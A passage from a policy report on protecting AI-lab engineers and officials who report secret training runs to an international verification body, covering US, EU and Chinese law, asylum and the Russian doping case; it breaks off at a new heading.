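They also describe an ideal version of the private visits, in which each person gives a single yes-or-no answer and the verification body and the state see only the combined result. This would reveal very little else and make it hard to identify any individual, but the state could threaten to punish the whole group if anyone reported a violation. Harack and colleagues conclude that whistleblower systems can help in relatively open areas, such as academic research in open societies, but not with armed forces or secret government projects.

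This conclusion is probably too pessimistic for a commercial developer. Harack and colleagues deliberately make pessimistic assumptions, including that a treaty may have to cover even the most sensitive military and intelligence uses of AI. They also underestimate what people can reveal by accident. For example, a technician who wants to protect the secret run may still mention a repair in a hall that was supposed to be idle.

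Their point about hidden witnesses is harder to answer. All the calculations above assume that the 20 engineers are among the 500 declared staff. If the state leaves them off the list, the body will never interview them, however many rounds it holds, and will have to rely on former colleagues to mention them. If 60 of the other 480 once worked with the missing engineers, a random round of 50 would include about six people who might know where they went.

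## Protecting staff from their employer

An AI developer can punish or silence people in several ways without its government's help. For example, a former employee who could tell an interviewer where missing engineers went may still own a stake in the company, or may have signed a contract not to discuss it. Laws against retaliation limit this, but they mostly protect people who report to their own country's authorities, so they usually wouldn't cover an engineer who reports to a foreign or international body.

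### How a company can keep people quiet

Until May 2024, OpenAI made departing staff sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. Those who refused stood to lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. The promise covered even criticism based on publicly known facts, according to *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* by LawAI, a legal think tank. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts that Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, risked losing nearly $2 million by refusing to sign. After the press reported the terms, OpenAI apologised and promised to drop them from future contracts.

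In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns. Ordinary whistleblower laws did not help, because they protect people who report illegal acts, and the risks that worried the signatories came mostly from legal activities. The signatories asked companies to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation. A verification body could be such an organisation, although the letter was about safety risks, not treaties.

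Confidentiality agreements can keep staff silent even when a court would refuse to enforce them. LawAI explains that American law usually lets adults sign away their rights, with exceptions for important public policies. An engineer cannot know beforehand whether a judge will apply an exception, and few people want to risk a lawsuit to find out. Many contracts also require staff to take disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court. This keeps the dispute out of public view, so a verification body might never learn that a developer had dismissed someone for raising a concern.

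Equity makes dismissal more expensive for AI staff than for most employees. Ganz and Koch (2026), in *AI Whistleblowing Law*, cite self-reported median pay of about $557,000 a year for engineers at Anthropic, 44 to 57 per cent of it in equity. They also point out that many people in the industry are not American citizens and depend on their employer to sponsor their visa. Someone on an H-1B, the main American visa for skilled workers, generally has up to 60 days after losing a job to find another sponsor, change status or leave the country, and it is much harder to pursue a retaliation claim from abroad.

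### The rules at the end of 2026

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has prohibited developers of the largest models from punishing "covered employees" who report a catastrophic risk or a breach of the Act, and from making contracts that prevent such reports. According to the text on FindLaw, the Act also requires the larger companies to run an anonymous internal reporting channel. They must send the person who made the report a monthly update and share reports with their directors every quarter, excluding any director accused in a report.

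From August 2026, the European Union's AI Act applies the 2019 Whistleblower Directive to reports of breaches of the Act. The Directive covers employees, contractors and former staff. It requires authorities to acknowledge a report within seven days and give substantive feedback within three months. The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, opened an online tool for anonymous reports in November 2025.

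The United States has no equivalent federal law. U.S. Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), a bill, would protect AI staff nationwide. Its main sponsor, Senator Chuck Grassley, tried to pass it by unanimous consent in late September 2026, a shortcut that any one senator can block. The bill was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Grassley and a colleague had also proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. As of mid-November, Congress still had to negotiate and pass the defence bill, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). If neither the whistleblower bill nor the amendment passes before the current Congress ends in January, supporters will have to reintroduce the protections in the next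 one.

New York's Attorney General, Letitia James, asked workers in 2026 to report unsafe or illegal conduct at AI companies through a secure portal, according to a law firm's summary on Mondaq. Her request created no new protection, so workers who respond rely on the state's general whistleblower law. From 1 January 2027 she will be able to sue developers under the RAISE Act, which requires them to disclose their safety measures and report incidents.

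| | California (SB 53) | European Union | Federal bill (not yet law) | New York |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who | Employees who deal with the risk of critical safety incidents | Employees, contractors, former staff and their helpers | Current and former employees and contractors | Employees and contractors |
| What | Catastrophic risks; breaches of SB 53 | Breaches of the AI Act | Breaches of federal law; substantial and specific dangers | Breaches of law; substantial and specific dangers |
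| To whom | State Attorney General, federal authorities, certain colleagues | Employer, national authorities, EU bodies; sometimes the public | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, employer | Employer, American public bodies |
| Remedy | Court orders, legal fees | Interim relief, compensation under national law | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages | Reinstatement, back pay |
| Names a treaty body? | No | No | No | No |

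A bipartisan package in the House of Representatives would replace the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules, according to a co-author's office quoted in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). An early draft included its own whistleblower protections, so staff could gain or lose depending on the final wording.

### Who and what the laws leave out

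Critics of SB 53 have concentrated on its definition of a covered employee as someone "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents" (also on FindLaw). Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* calls this quite narrow. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments reduced the number of people who qualify. The definition's scope is also unclear. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that a court could include everyone who works on information security, since theft of a model can be a critical safety incident, or only part of the safety team.

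The definition of a covered employee matters less when a company has broken the law. An older section of California's Labor Code protects any employee who reports a legal violation to the government, including a violation of SB 53. Covered employees can also report catastrophic risks when no law has been broken. But a catastrophic risk must threaten death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. An engineer who knows only that a training run is too large would struggle to show that it poses such a risk.

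In the invented case, protection for an engineer on the secret run would therefore depend on whether the cap was part of domestic law. If Congress had enacted the cap, the older section would protect the engineer for reporting the run to an American authority. If the cap existed only in a treaty, the developer could argue that it had broken no law, because American courts often refuse to enforce a treaty until Congress passes a law to carry it out.

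SB 53 also applies only to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. In January 2026, LawAI knew of only two such developers, OpenAI and xAI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations, so a company could exceed that limit almost a hundredfold and still fall outside SB 53.

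Neither California law covers contractors, although LawAI notes that AI companies often use them to test models for dangerous abilities. Legislators removed protection for outside evaluators from SB 53 at the last minute, according to Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*. A developer can still use a confidentiality agreement to stop an evaluator from telling a regulator about a catastrophic risk. A verification body that relied on embedded evaluators would first need to make sure they were protected.

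The federal bill would cover contractors and protect reports of a failure to respond to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. An engineer could reasonably argue that secretly breaking an arms control agreement endangers national security, but the developer might reply that falling behind a rival would be more dangerous.

### Reporting to a foreign or international body

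Suppose the engineer tells an international verification body about the run, and the developer finds out and fires the engineer. SB 53 would not help, because it does not cover disclosures to foreign or international bodies. The older California section also protects people who give information to "any public body conducting an investigation". A lawyer might persuade a judge that this includes international inspectors, but the engineer could not count on that when deciding whether to risk their career.

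The federal bill is similarly unclear. It would protect reports to "a regulatory or law enforcement agency" without saying whose, and a court would probably assume that Congress meant an American one. The bill would also protect only lawful acts, and under American law someone who wrongfully discloses a trade secret can face a lawsuit or criminal charges. Even the number of chips in a data centre might count as a trade secret. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 makes an exception for people who report a suspected violation of law in confidence to a lawyer or to a federal, state or local official, but not to a foreign official or an international inspector.

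European law comes closest to what a treaty would need. The EU Whistleblower Directive protects reports to EU institutions as well as national ones, so an engineer in Germany can report to the EU's AI Office instead of the German government. But the Directive does not list bodies outside the EU, such as an international inspectorate. It does protect people who go public when there is an imminent danger to the public interest, so an engineer might be safer talking to a newspaper than reporting privately to inspectors. The AI Act also does not apply to AI systems that a state uses only for military, defence or national security purposes, and a government would probably place a forbidden project in that category.

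An engineer in any of these places could instead report to a national regulator, which could pass the information to the verification body. This would work if the developer was deceiving its own government. If the government had ordered the run, the regulator might suppress the report and give the engineer's name to the people in charge. SB 53 also excludes the lawful activity of the federal government from its definition of catastrophic risk, so a federal project could fall outside the Act even if it was very dangerous.

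### Do anti-retaliation laws work?

Whistleblower laws do not guarantee protection. Transparency International's *Whistleblower protection in 2026* (2026) counts about 150 countries with some legal protection and roughly 60 with fairly comprehensive laws. It says that in many countries investigations stall and remedies are weak, so the main problem there is now enforcement. More than half of the 30 whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample suffered retaliation.

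The most discouraging figures come from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which protects people who report fraud at American public companies. The law professor Richard Moberly studied more than 700 decisions from the Act's first three years and found that employees won 3.6 per cent of cases at the first stage and 6.5 per cent of appeals. He also found that officials had interpreted the Act too strictly and sometimes misapplied it. The figures exclude settlements, which may have helped some employees, and some of the claims were probably weak. The figures are still relevant to AI because the federal bill would send complaints through the same Labor Department procedure.

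Protecting staff is difficult largely because it is hard to prove why an employer acted. A company rarely writes down that it dismissed someone for reporting a violation, and it can usually find another reason. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. Sayidali and colleagues report that the company said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders cannot tell who is right, and the company holds most of the relevant emails.

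Legislators have tried to make retaliation cases easier for employees to win by changing what each side must prove. Under SB 53, the employee has to show that the report was more likely than not a contributing factor in the dismissal. The company must then prove, by the stricter standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Sarbanes-Oxley has a similar rule, and in 2024 the US Supreme Court confirmed that an employee using it does not have to prove that the employer meant to retaliate. That case was brought by Trevor Murray, whom the bank UBS dismissed in 2012. In 2025 an appeals court ordered a new trial because of an error in the jury instructions, so Murray still had no final result 13 years after his dismissal.

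Under SB 53, a judge can order a company to stop retaliating while the case continues. The judge needs only reasonable cause to believe that a violation occurred, and must consider whether the retaliation would frighten other staff. An appeal does not suspend the order. The federal bill would be slower, making an employee wait up to 180 days for the Labor Department before going to court. An H-1B holder who loses a job normally has 60 days to find a new one.

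Penalties for retaliation are also small compared with the companies' revenue. California's Labor Commissioner can impose a fine of up to $10,000, which a company with annual revenue of $500 million earns in less than 11 minutes. LawAI expects private lawsuits to deter companies more, because employees could also win damages. Tech Policy Press is less hopeful and expects long arguments over which damages SB 53 allows.

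The value of the federal bill's double back pay depends largely on whether "pay" includes equity. If half of an engineer's $557,000 annual compensation is equity and a court counts only salary, the doubled award would only replace what the engineer lost that year. Ganz and Koch think courts would probably include equity, but want the law to say so.

These weaknesses raise the rewards a verification body would have to pay. The engineer who stood to lose $10 million from discovery needed a reward of $20 million. If the law fully compensated 1 in 20 people who suffered retaliation, which is close to Moberly's success rates, that engineer would still need $19 million. If it compensated half of them, $10 million would be enough.

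Nobody yet knows how well SB 53 works. From 2027, California's Attorney General must publish a yearly summary of the reports that covered employees send, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*. The summary will give a first idea of how many people use the law, but it won't show how many had concerns and didn't report them.

### The companies' case for limits

Companies have good reasons to restrict what staff disclose. LawAI argues that if the law protected every disclosure about advanced models, a company could steal a competitor's secrets by hiring someone who knew them. Developers would then have less reason to invest in research. Publishing details of a dangerous ability could also help criminals or foreign governments copy it.

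This argument is stronger when the report goes abroad. The federal bill would protect people who report security lapses that might let a "foreign entity" acquire advanced AI. An American engineer who gave a model's code to an international body might expose a treaty violation and also cause such a lapse. A developer could reasonably fear that one of the body's officials would pass the code to a competitor in the rival state.

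The limits on what visitors may tell the verification body already keep code out of their reports. A company could therefore still ban staff from copying files and discussing algorithms, as long as it gave up any right to stop them from telling the body what those limits allow. OpenAI's old exit terms are harder to defend as a way to protect secrets, since a ban on repeating public facts protects a company's reputation instead.

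Companies may also prefer staff to report internally first. SB 53 encourages this with its internal channel but lets covered employees go straight to the authorities, and an AI agreement should keep that option.

### What an implementing law would have to say

Each party would need a national law that explicitly protects staff who report to the verification body, including its interviewers. The law should cover any breach of the agreement that staff suspect on reasonable grounds, even one that domestic law does not prohibit. It should also extend trade-secret immunity to confidential reports that stay within the limits the parties have agreed.

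Protection should cover contractors, suppliers, former staff and outside evaluators, since any of them may know about a violation. Ganz and Koch recommend also protecting people whom an employer wrongly believes to be whistleblowers. This matters more under an AI agreement than elsewhere, because the private visits keep employers from knowing who has reported. A manager who guesses may dismiss an engineer who reported nothing, and a law that covered only people who had made a report would not protect that engineer.

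Staff need the same protection for their interview answers as for voluntary reports. Ganz and Koch warn that employers may argue that someone who raises a concern as part of their normal job is not a whistleblower. A developer could make the same argument about an engineer who revealed a secret training run while answering a compulsory question.

The law should void any contract term that prevents staff from reporting, sends retaliation claims to arbitration or takes away vested equity because of a report. Ganz and Koch propose letting visa holders stay temporarily if there is reasonable cause to believe that the conduct they reported took place. The verification body could confirm in a confidential statement that the person's information was credible, so that immigration officials would not have to investigate the training run themselves. Fines should be a share of the employer's revenue,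 because a fixed sum that would ruin a small supplier would hardly affect a large developer.

Employees would need a special rule to prove retaliation. Ganz and Koch recommend that courts presume retaliation if an employer punishes someone within 90 days of a report, a rule they take from a California law. If the private visits triggered this presumption and took place every three months, it would apply to almost every dismissal at the developer, including justified ones. Limiting the presumption to actual reports would force employees to reveal in court that they had made one.

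The body could confirm the report to the judge under seal, but the company might still guess from the lawsuit who made it. The body's promise to cover lost pay should therefore not depend on a court case. The body could recover the money from the company later as part of a general penalty. This would protect people who want compensation but cannot risk identifying themselves.

All of this has to be in place before the agreement takes effect. An engineer who reports in the first month, while the legislature is still debating the bill, would have to rely on existing laws, none of which names the verification body.

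## Protecting people who report on their own government

A law against retaliation can make a developer compensate an engineer it dismissed. It helps much less if the government ordered the secret training run, because that government also controls the police, the prosecutors and the border, and can treat the report as espionage. The engineer would then need other states to protect them. Russian insiders were in this position when they exposed a doping scheme that their own government was hiding from international testers.

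### Secrecy and espionage offences

In the United States, the main danger is the Espionage Act of 1917. Section 793 of the U.S. Code, *Gathering, transmitting or losing defense information*, allows up to ten years in prison for wilfully giving national defence information to anyone "not entitled to receive it". If the information is spoken, prosecutors must also show that the person had reason to believe it could harm the United States or help a foreign country. The recipient does not have to be a spy. A court applied the section to Samuel Morison, a government employee who leaked to a British magazine, according to a case note in a file released by the CIA (2018).

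Violating Section 794 of the U.S. Code, *Gathering or delivering defense information to aid foreign government*, carries a prison sentence of up to life. The section applies to people who give defence information to a foreign government, or to any of its officials or citizens, with reason to believe that it will be used to a foreign nation's advantage. An engineer who reports a military AI training run probably knows that the rival state will benefit from the information. Speaking to an interviewer from a third country would give the engineer no more legal protection, because the section covers foreign citizens as well as governments.

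Both sections concern national defence, so they might not apply if a company kept the run secret for commercial reasons. However, the Economic Espionage Act of 1996 allows up to 15 years in prison for passing on trade secrets to benefit a foreign government.

The *Criminal Law of the People's Republic of China* (2020) covers disclosures to more recipients. Article 111 applies to anyone who illegally provides state secrets or "intelligence" to an overseas organisation, institution or individual, which would include an international verification body. Chinese courts can treat unpublished information as intelligence even if it is not classified. Under the Supreme People's Court's *Interpretations of Certain Issues Regarding the Specific Laws to be Used* (2000), the article also covers sending intelligence over the internet.

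| Provision | Offence | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| US, section 793 | Giving defence information to someone not entitled to it | Up to 10 years |
| US, section 794 | Giving it to a foreign government or its citizens | Up to life; death in some cases |
| US, section 798 | Disclosing classified information about codes or communications intelligence | Up to 10 years |
| China, Article 109 | Defection by a state official | Up to 5 years; 5 to 10 if serious |
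| China, Article 110 | Joining an espionage organisation or accepting its missions | 10 years to life; 3 to 10 years if minor |
| China, Article 111 | Illegally providing secrets or intelligence to recipients overseas | 5 to 10 years; up to 5 if minor; 10 to life if especially serious |

Chinese courts can also impose the death penalty under Articles 110 and 111 if the harm to the state is extremely serious. American courts can do so under section 794 if the disclosure led to the death of an American agent or directly concerned nuclear weapons, war plans or another "major element of defense strategy". A prosecutor might argue that a secret military AI project fits the last description.

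Other legal powers would make it hard to report at all. The *Counterespionage Law of the People's Republic of China* (National People's Congress, 2023) requires anyone who discovers espionage to report it to the state security authorities, and the state rewards people who do. A colleague who noticed an engineer's report would therefore have a duty and a financial reason to inform on the engineer. With approval from a city-level security office, officers can examine people's electronic devices. They can also stop a suspect from leaving China and, in complex cases, question a suspect for up to 24 hours.

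American law can also punish people who help. The U.S. Code's *Espionage and Censorship* chapter allows up to ten years in prison for hiding someone who has committed, or is about to commit, an offence under section 793 or 794.

### Could a treaty exempt reports to the verification body?

Parties could agree to make it legal to give the verification body certain information, but each would probably have to write this into its criminal law. Section 793 applies only if the recipient is not entitled to the information, so a national law could entitle the body to receive it. Article 111 applies only if the person provides the information "illegally", so a national law could make reports to the body legal. Section 794 has no such condition, so Congress would have to add an exemption.

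Congress has written a similar exemption before. Section 798 of the U.S. Code, which protects secrets about codes and communications intelligence, does not stop anyone from giving information to a congressional committee "upon lawful demand". If an AI exemption copied this wording, it would protect an engineer who answers an interviewer's question but not one who volunteers the same facts. The exemption should protect both, and anyone who helps them. It should also cover rewards, because a person convicted under section 793 forfeits any money that came directly or indirectly from a foreign government, and a person convicted under section 794 forfeits the proceeds regardless of who paid them.

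The exemption would cover only what the parties had agreed staff may tell the body, so handing over a model would remain a crime. Without that limit, neither government would likely agree.

A government that is breaking the agreement may also ignore the exemption. It could charge the engineer with fraud or corruption instead, or hold the trial in secret. The exemption would still reassure staff in states that are complying, who could otherwise be imprisoned for a mistaken report. It would also give a foreign court a reason to refuse extradition, especially if the agreement required parties to refuse it whenever the charges appear to be punishment for reporting.

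### The whistleblower article in a draft agreement

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues includes an article on whistleblowers because nuclear safeguards lack one. They point out that neither the Non-Proliferation Treaty nor the IAEA's safeguards protect informants from their own government, so any protection has to come from that state's law.

The article protects employees, contractors, suppliers, researchers, public officials and anyone else with relevant information. It also protects family members and close associates who help the whistleblower or are in danger because of the report. Reports may cover actual or planned violations, and other activities that pose a serious risk of human extinction. Parties may not respond with dismissal, criminal charges, violence, imprisonment or restrictions on movement, among other things. China's exit bans would therefore breach the article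 if officials used them against a whistleblower.

To qualify, a person must provide "credible information" in good faith. Both conditions could exclude useful witnesses. At least a third of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample had a grudge, which a hostile government could call bad faith. In 2013, Britain dropped good faith as a condition of protection for whistleblowing employees, though bad faith can still reduce their compensation. An engineer also cannot know before reporting whether officials will find the information credible. It would be safer to protect anyone who had reasonable grounds to believe the information was true.

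The draft protects people who report to any party to the agreement, as well as those who report to its technical body. It would therefore protect an American engineer who told Chinese intelligence about a secret run, or a Chinese engineer who told the CIA. Few governments would accept that. Limiting protection to reports made to the technical body would be easier to negotiate, but it would not protect people who could reach only a foreign embassy.

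The draft agreement requires the technical body to keep secure and confidential channels, with the option of anonymity, and to disclose a whistleblower's identity only when strictly necessary. But another paragraph of the same article requires the body to give the American and Chinese governments all the information it receives, unfiltered. If an engineer in either country reported their own government, the body would have conflicting duties. The draft needs an explicit exception for sources' names and identifying details. It also calls for each party to connect its domestic reporting channels to the body's. If a state is cheating, reports made through its domestic channel could go straight to its security service.

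The article provides for incentives but sets no payment. Scher and colleagues note that states could offer money, but that this might look like paying citizens to defect. Instead, parties would offer whistleblowers and their families asylum or humanitarian protection, travel documents and help with secure transit. Scher and Thiergart also include asylum guarantees in their version of a whistleblower programme, and Baker and colleagues mention asylum as a possible incentive.

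Mistreating a whistleblower would itself violate the agreement. The agreement's Executive Council could respond with closer monitoring, a demand to give up AI hardware, or a call for sanctions. But the council's first members would be the United States and China, so either country could be judging its own conduct. An independent panel should decide whether retaliation has taken place.

### Would a whistleblower qualify as a refugee?

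Under the 1951 Refugee Convention, a refugee must be outside their own country and have a well-founded fear of persecution for reasons of race, religion, nationality, political opinion or membership of a particular social group. They must also be unable to rely on their own state for protection, or unwilling to because of that fear.

An engineer who has reported a secret state project could probably show a well-founded fear of persecution. In 1987 the US Supreme Court indicated that even a one-in-ten chance of persecution could be enough. The engineer would find it harder to prove the reason for the persecution. The government would say that it was enforcing a secrecy law, and people who flee ordinary punishment for a crime are not normally refugees. The engineer would have to show that the government was really punishing an actual or perceived political opinion.

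Some courts have accepted this argument from whistleblowers. In *Grava v. INS* (2000), an American appeals court held that exposing corrupt officials can be a political act, but is not always one. An engineer who opposes a secret government policy may have an even stronger claim, though one who reports for a $20 million reward may find it harder to persuade a judge that the act was political. Scher and colleagues therefore suggest that states may need to amend the Refugee Convention, or add a supplementary agreement, to recognise AI whistleblowing as a cause of persecution.

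In a footnote, they also suggest that parties might explore treating the deliberate pursuit of superintelligence as a crime against humanity, which could make matters worse. The Refugee Convention excludes people if there are serious reasons to suspect them of such a crime, so an engineer who had worked on the forbidden project and then exposed it might lose refugee status.

States could avoid these uncertainties by promising residence directly. Scher and colleagues cite two American precedents. A 1949 law allowed the CIA to bring in up to 100 defectors a year with their immediate families, and a 1992 law offered up to 750 visas to scientists from the former Soviet Union. Beri and Baker suggest the S visa, which the United States gives to some foreign informants. But it is meant for information about organised crime and terrorism, so Congress would probably have to widen its scope.

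Christoph Meili, one of the people in Beri and Baker's sample, was a guard at a Swiss bank who rescued Holocaust-era records from the shredder in 1997. Swiss prosecutors investigated him for breaking bank secrecy, and he received death threats. Congress passed a law specifically to let him and his family settle in the United States, but a verification body could not count on such a law for every engineer who came forward.

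### The Russian doping case

The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) sets rules for drug testing in sport and accredits the laboratories that analyse athletes' samples. Russia took part in this system while its officials helped athletes to evade it. The case resembles what an AI verification body might face, because the state controlled both the people being tested and the laboratory that tested them.

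Vitaly Stepanov worked for Russia's national anti-doping agency. In 2010 he began telling the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) that officials were covering up doping, and he kept writing for years. WADA had no power at the time to investigate inside a country. His wife, the runner Yuliya Stepanova, had taken banned drugs and received a two-year ban in 2013. She then secretly recorded athletes and coaches discussing doping. A WADA investigator put the couple in touch with the German journalist Hajo Seppelt, and they left Russia with their young son shortly before Seppelt's film appeared in December 2014.

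The discus thrower Darya Pishchalnikova fared worse after she wrote to WADA in 2012 about organised doping. According to *The New York Times*, WADA passed her message to Russian sports officials. In 2013, Russia's athletics federation banned her for ten years, officially for a second positive test.

After Seppelt's film, a WADA commission confirmed much of what the Stepanovs had said, and the world governing body for athletics suspended Russia in November 2015. The commission also accused Grigory Rodchenkov, who ran the Moscow testing laboratory, of destroying more than 1,400 samples before inspectors could collect them. He resigned and flew to Los Angeles with the help of an American film-maker. In February 2016 two former heads of Russia's anti-doping agency died within two weeks of each other, though nobody has proved foul play.

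That May, Rodchenkov told *The New York Times* how Russia had cheated at the 2014 Winter Olympics in Sochi. At night, his staff passed athletes' urine through a hole in the laboratory wall. Security service officers opened the supposedly tamper-proof bottles, and the staff replaced the contents with clean urine collected months before. Richard McLaren, a law professor, investigated for WADA, and his team found scratches inside bottle caps, salt levels no healthy person could produce, and male DNA in samples from two female ice hockey players. McLaren concluded that more than 1,000 athletes had been involved in or benefited from the cover-up between 2011 and 2015.

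This physical evidence made it much harder to dismiss Rodchenkov as a liar, but it did not settle every case. In 2018 the Court of Arbitration for Sport overturned the Olympic bans of 28 Russian athletes because it found too little evidence against each of them.

The insiders faced serious consequences. Rodchenkov lives in hiding in the United States, reportedly under government protection, while his wife and children stayed in Russia. Russia charged him with abuse of office and sought his extradition. WADA later found that someone had planted false messages in the Moscow laboratory's data to make it look as though he had extorted money from athletes. The Stepanovs moved to the United States and kept their address secret. In 2016 hackers broke into Stepanova's account in the database where athletes record their whereabouts.

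She also lost her chance to compete at that year's Olympics. Athletics' world governing body had cleared her to run as a neutral athlete, but the International Olympic Committee refused, saying that she had doped and had spoken out only after her ban. It invited the couple to watch the Games as guests. An AI engineer who saw an international body treat an accomplice this way would have good reason to keep quiet.

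Stepanov contacted WADA in 2010, but it did not gain investigative powers until 2015 or open a dedicated whistleblower programme until 2017. A delay like that would be far too long for an AI agreement, so the verification body needs both from its first day.

### Getting out

Asylum helps only people who can leave their country. Someone who takes refuge in an embassy may be stuck there for a long time, because the host government does not have to let them out of the country. The Chinese physicist Fang Lizhi entered the American embassy in Beijing in June 1989, and China did not let him leave the country until just over a year later. People who took refuge in the verification body's own building would face the same problem.

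An interview abroad is a better route to protection. If the inspected state has agreed to let interviewees travel with close family, an engineer can ask for protection on arrival without having said anything at home. The state would know this, and might refuse to let anyone travel after the first defection. The body should therefore keep this route for people in serious danger. Most whistleblowers would be safer staying at home unidentified, since defecting would reveal who had reported.

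Host states should also agree beforehand that they will not hand engineers over to the rival's AI developers. Otherwise the inspected state could fairly describe asylum as a way of poaching its staff. Engineers who want to emigrate might invent violations. To discourage this, host states could offer temporary shelter at first and grant permanent residence only if the body finds that the report was honest and contained information an outsider would not have had.

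### Families left behind

Rodchenkov's separation from his family would deter many people with children. The draft agreement extends protection to relatives and close associates, but an engineer may have parents, siblings and in-laws who cannot or will not move. Their government can fire those who stay, question them or stop them from travelling.

The body could ask each whistleblower for a confidential list of relatives at risk and check on them regularly. It would have to check on the families of many staff, perhaps through the private visits, so that the checks don't reveal who reported. If the state already knows who reported, the body can check openly and treat any harm to relatives as a separate breach. These measures might restrain a government that values its reputation, but they would not protect a family that a government had decided to make an example of.

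### New identities

International criminal courts have experience protecting people who testify against powerful officials. At the International Criminal Court, a unit separate from the prosecution assesses the danger to each witness. Judges can withhold a witness's name from the public, have their face and voice disguised, or hear them in private. The court moves witnesses to another country only as a last resort. It has no territory, so it relies on states that have agreed to accept them. In 2010 it created a fund for states that were willing to take witnesses but could not afford to.

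The court's Kenyan cases show how a government can undermine such a system. William Ruto was Kenya's deputy president during his trial, and the court needed his government's cooperation. According to the prosecutor, 17 witnesses who had agreed to testify later withdrew. The judges ended the case in 2016, and one of them blamed witness interference and political meddling. A verification body has one advantage over a court, where defendants can usually demand to know who is accusing them: its inspectors can visit a site without naming the person who reported it.

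Beri and Baker recommend witness protection for AI whistleblowers who face threats of violence. At least three of the people in their sample who received death threats worked for private companies. The US witness protection programme has given new identities to about 19,000 witnesses and family members since 1971, and the agency that runs it says nobody who followed its rules has been killed. But most of those witnesses were hiding from criminals, whereas a state can search for a face in millions of photographs. Former colleagues may also recognise an AI researcher's work, so a researcher with a new name would probably have to stop publishing and leave the field.

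### Income

Giving up AI research could cost an engineer several hundred thousand dollars a year. Scher and colleagues describe a scheme that might help. The International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994, paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do peaceful research so they would not sell their skills to other states. A similar centre in a neutral country could employ AI whistleblowers under their own names if that was safe.

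Others would need an allowance. If the body spent $400,000 a year on a household for five years, including security and housing, the total would be $2 million, a tenth of the $20 million reward calculated earlier for a single engineer. The body should guarantee this support to people who are forced to leave even if inspectors never confirm the violation, because they will need somewhere to live either way. It should also provide medical care. In the study of pharmaceutical whistleblowers that Beri and Baker cite, half of the 26 people interviewed reported stress-related health problems.

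### Reprisals abroad

Living in another country does not guarantee safety. Alexander Litvinenko, a former Russian security officer, died of polonium poisoning in London in 2006. Sergei Skripal, a Russian who had spied for Britain, was living there under his own name when he was targeted in the 2018 Salisbury attack. Freedom House, an American research organisation, counted more than 1,200 physical attacks, detentions and deportations that governments carried out or arranged against people abroad between 2014 and 2024.

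A state can more easily deny involvement in lawsuits and hacking. Three Russian biathletes sued Rodchenkov for defamation in New York, and a Russian billionaire paid their costs. The verification body's promise to cover legal costs should therefore extend to such lawsuits, and the body should keep whistleblowers' addresses off any computer connected to the internet.

More than 20 countries expelled Russian diplomats over the Salisbury attack, but they had to organise this after it happened. Parties to an AI agreement could agree in advance how they would respond to an attack on a whistleblower. The threat of retaliation would be more credible if it did not depend on the host country alone, since a small host country might hesitate to confront a powerful state.

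### Are open states at a disadvantage?

Protection will probably work better in an open state, where engineers can usually travel, hire a lawyer and talk to the press. If an agreement relies on whistleblowers, an American violation could therefore be easier to detect than a Chinese one. Suppose each of 20 engineers on a secret training run has a 5 per cent chance of reporting in the open state and a 0.5 per cent chance in the closed one. The chance of at least one report is then 64 per cent in the open state and about 10 per cent in the closed one.

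A lack of reports would also be stronger evidence of compliance in the open state than in the closed one. If each state had a 20 per cent chance of running such a project and nobody reported one, the chance would fall to about 8 per cent for the open state but only to 18 per cent for the closed one. The closed state would therefore learn much more about its rival than it revealed about itself.

One reply is that much of this imbalance already exists. An American engineer can contact a journalist without a treaty, so a whistleblower programme adds less in the United States than in a country without a free press. Suppose the programme raises each engineer's chance of reporting by half a percentage point in both an open and a closed state. The chance of at least one report rises from 10 to 18 per cent in the closed state, but only from 64 to 68 per cent in the open one. This reply assumes that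 the programme works equally well in both states, and if fear cancels its effect in the closed one, the gap widens.

Open states also punish people who reveal defence secrets. Edward Snowden faces charges under sections 793 and 798, and was stranded in a Moscow airport in 2013 after the United States cancelled his passport. He has lived in Russia since, which has made it easier for American officials to call him a traitor. An American engineer on a military project might be as frightened of reporting to an international body as a Chinese one. The imbalance between open and closed states is therefore probably larger for commercial developers than for secret government projects.

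Closed states do produce whistleblowers, as the doping case and the Soviet defectors show. But the Stepanovs could leave Russia by ordinary means, and Rodchenkov flew out after he resigned. Few people on a secret AI project could expect to travel so freely.

The parties could rely more on other methods where reports are least likely. A state that restricts its engineers' travel could accept more interviews abroad, or more inspections of its data centres. Such a state would probably object to unequal treatment, so the agreement should tie the extra checks to conduct rather than to a type of government. For example, any party that stopped an engineer from travelling to an interview would have to admit additional inspectors. An open state that classified a large AI project and kept its staff from travelling would face the same checks.

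## Checking a report and deciding what to do about it

Some whistleblowers' reports will be wrong, however well an agreement protects the people who make them. A verification body that acts on a false report harms an honest state and makes other governments slower to believe its next accusation. If it ignores a true report, a violation such as a secret training run continues. The body needs a quick way to test reports, and ways to respond short of a public accusation.

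### Four checks

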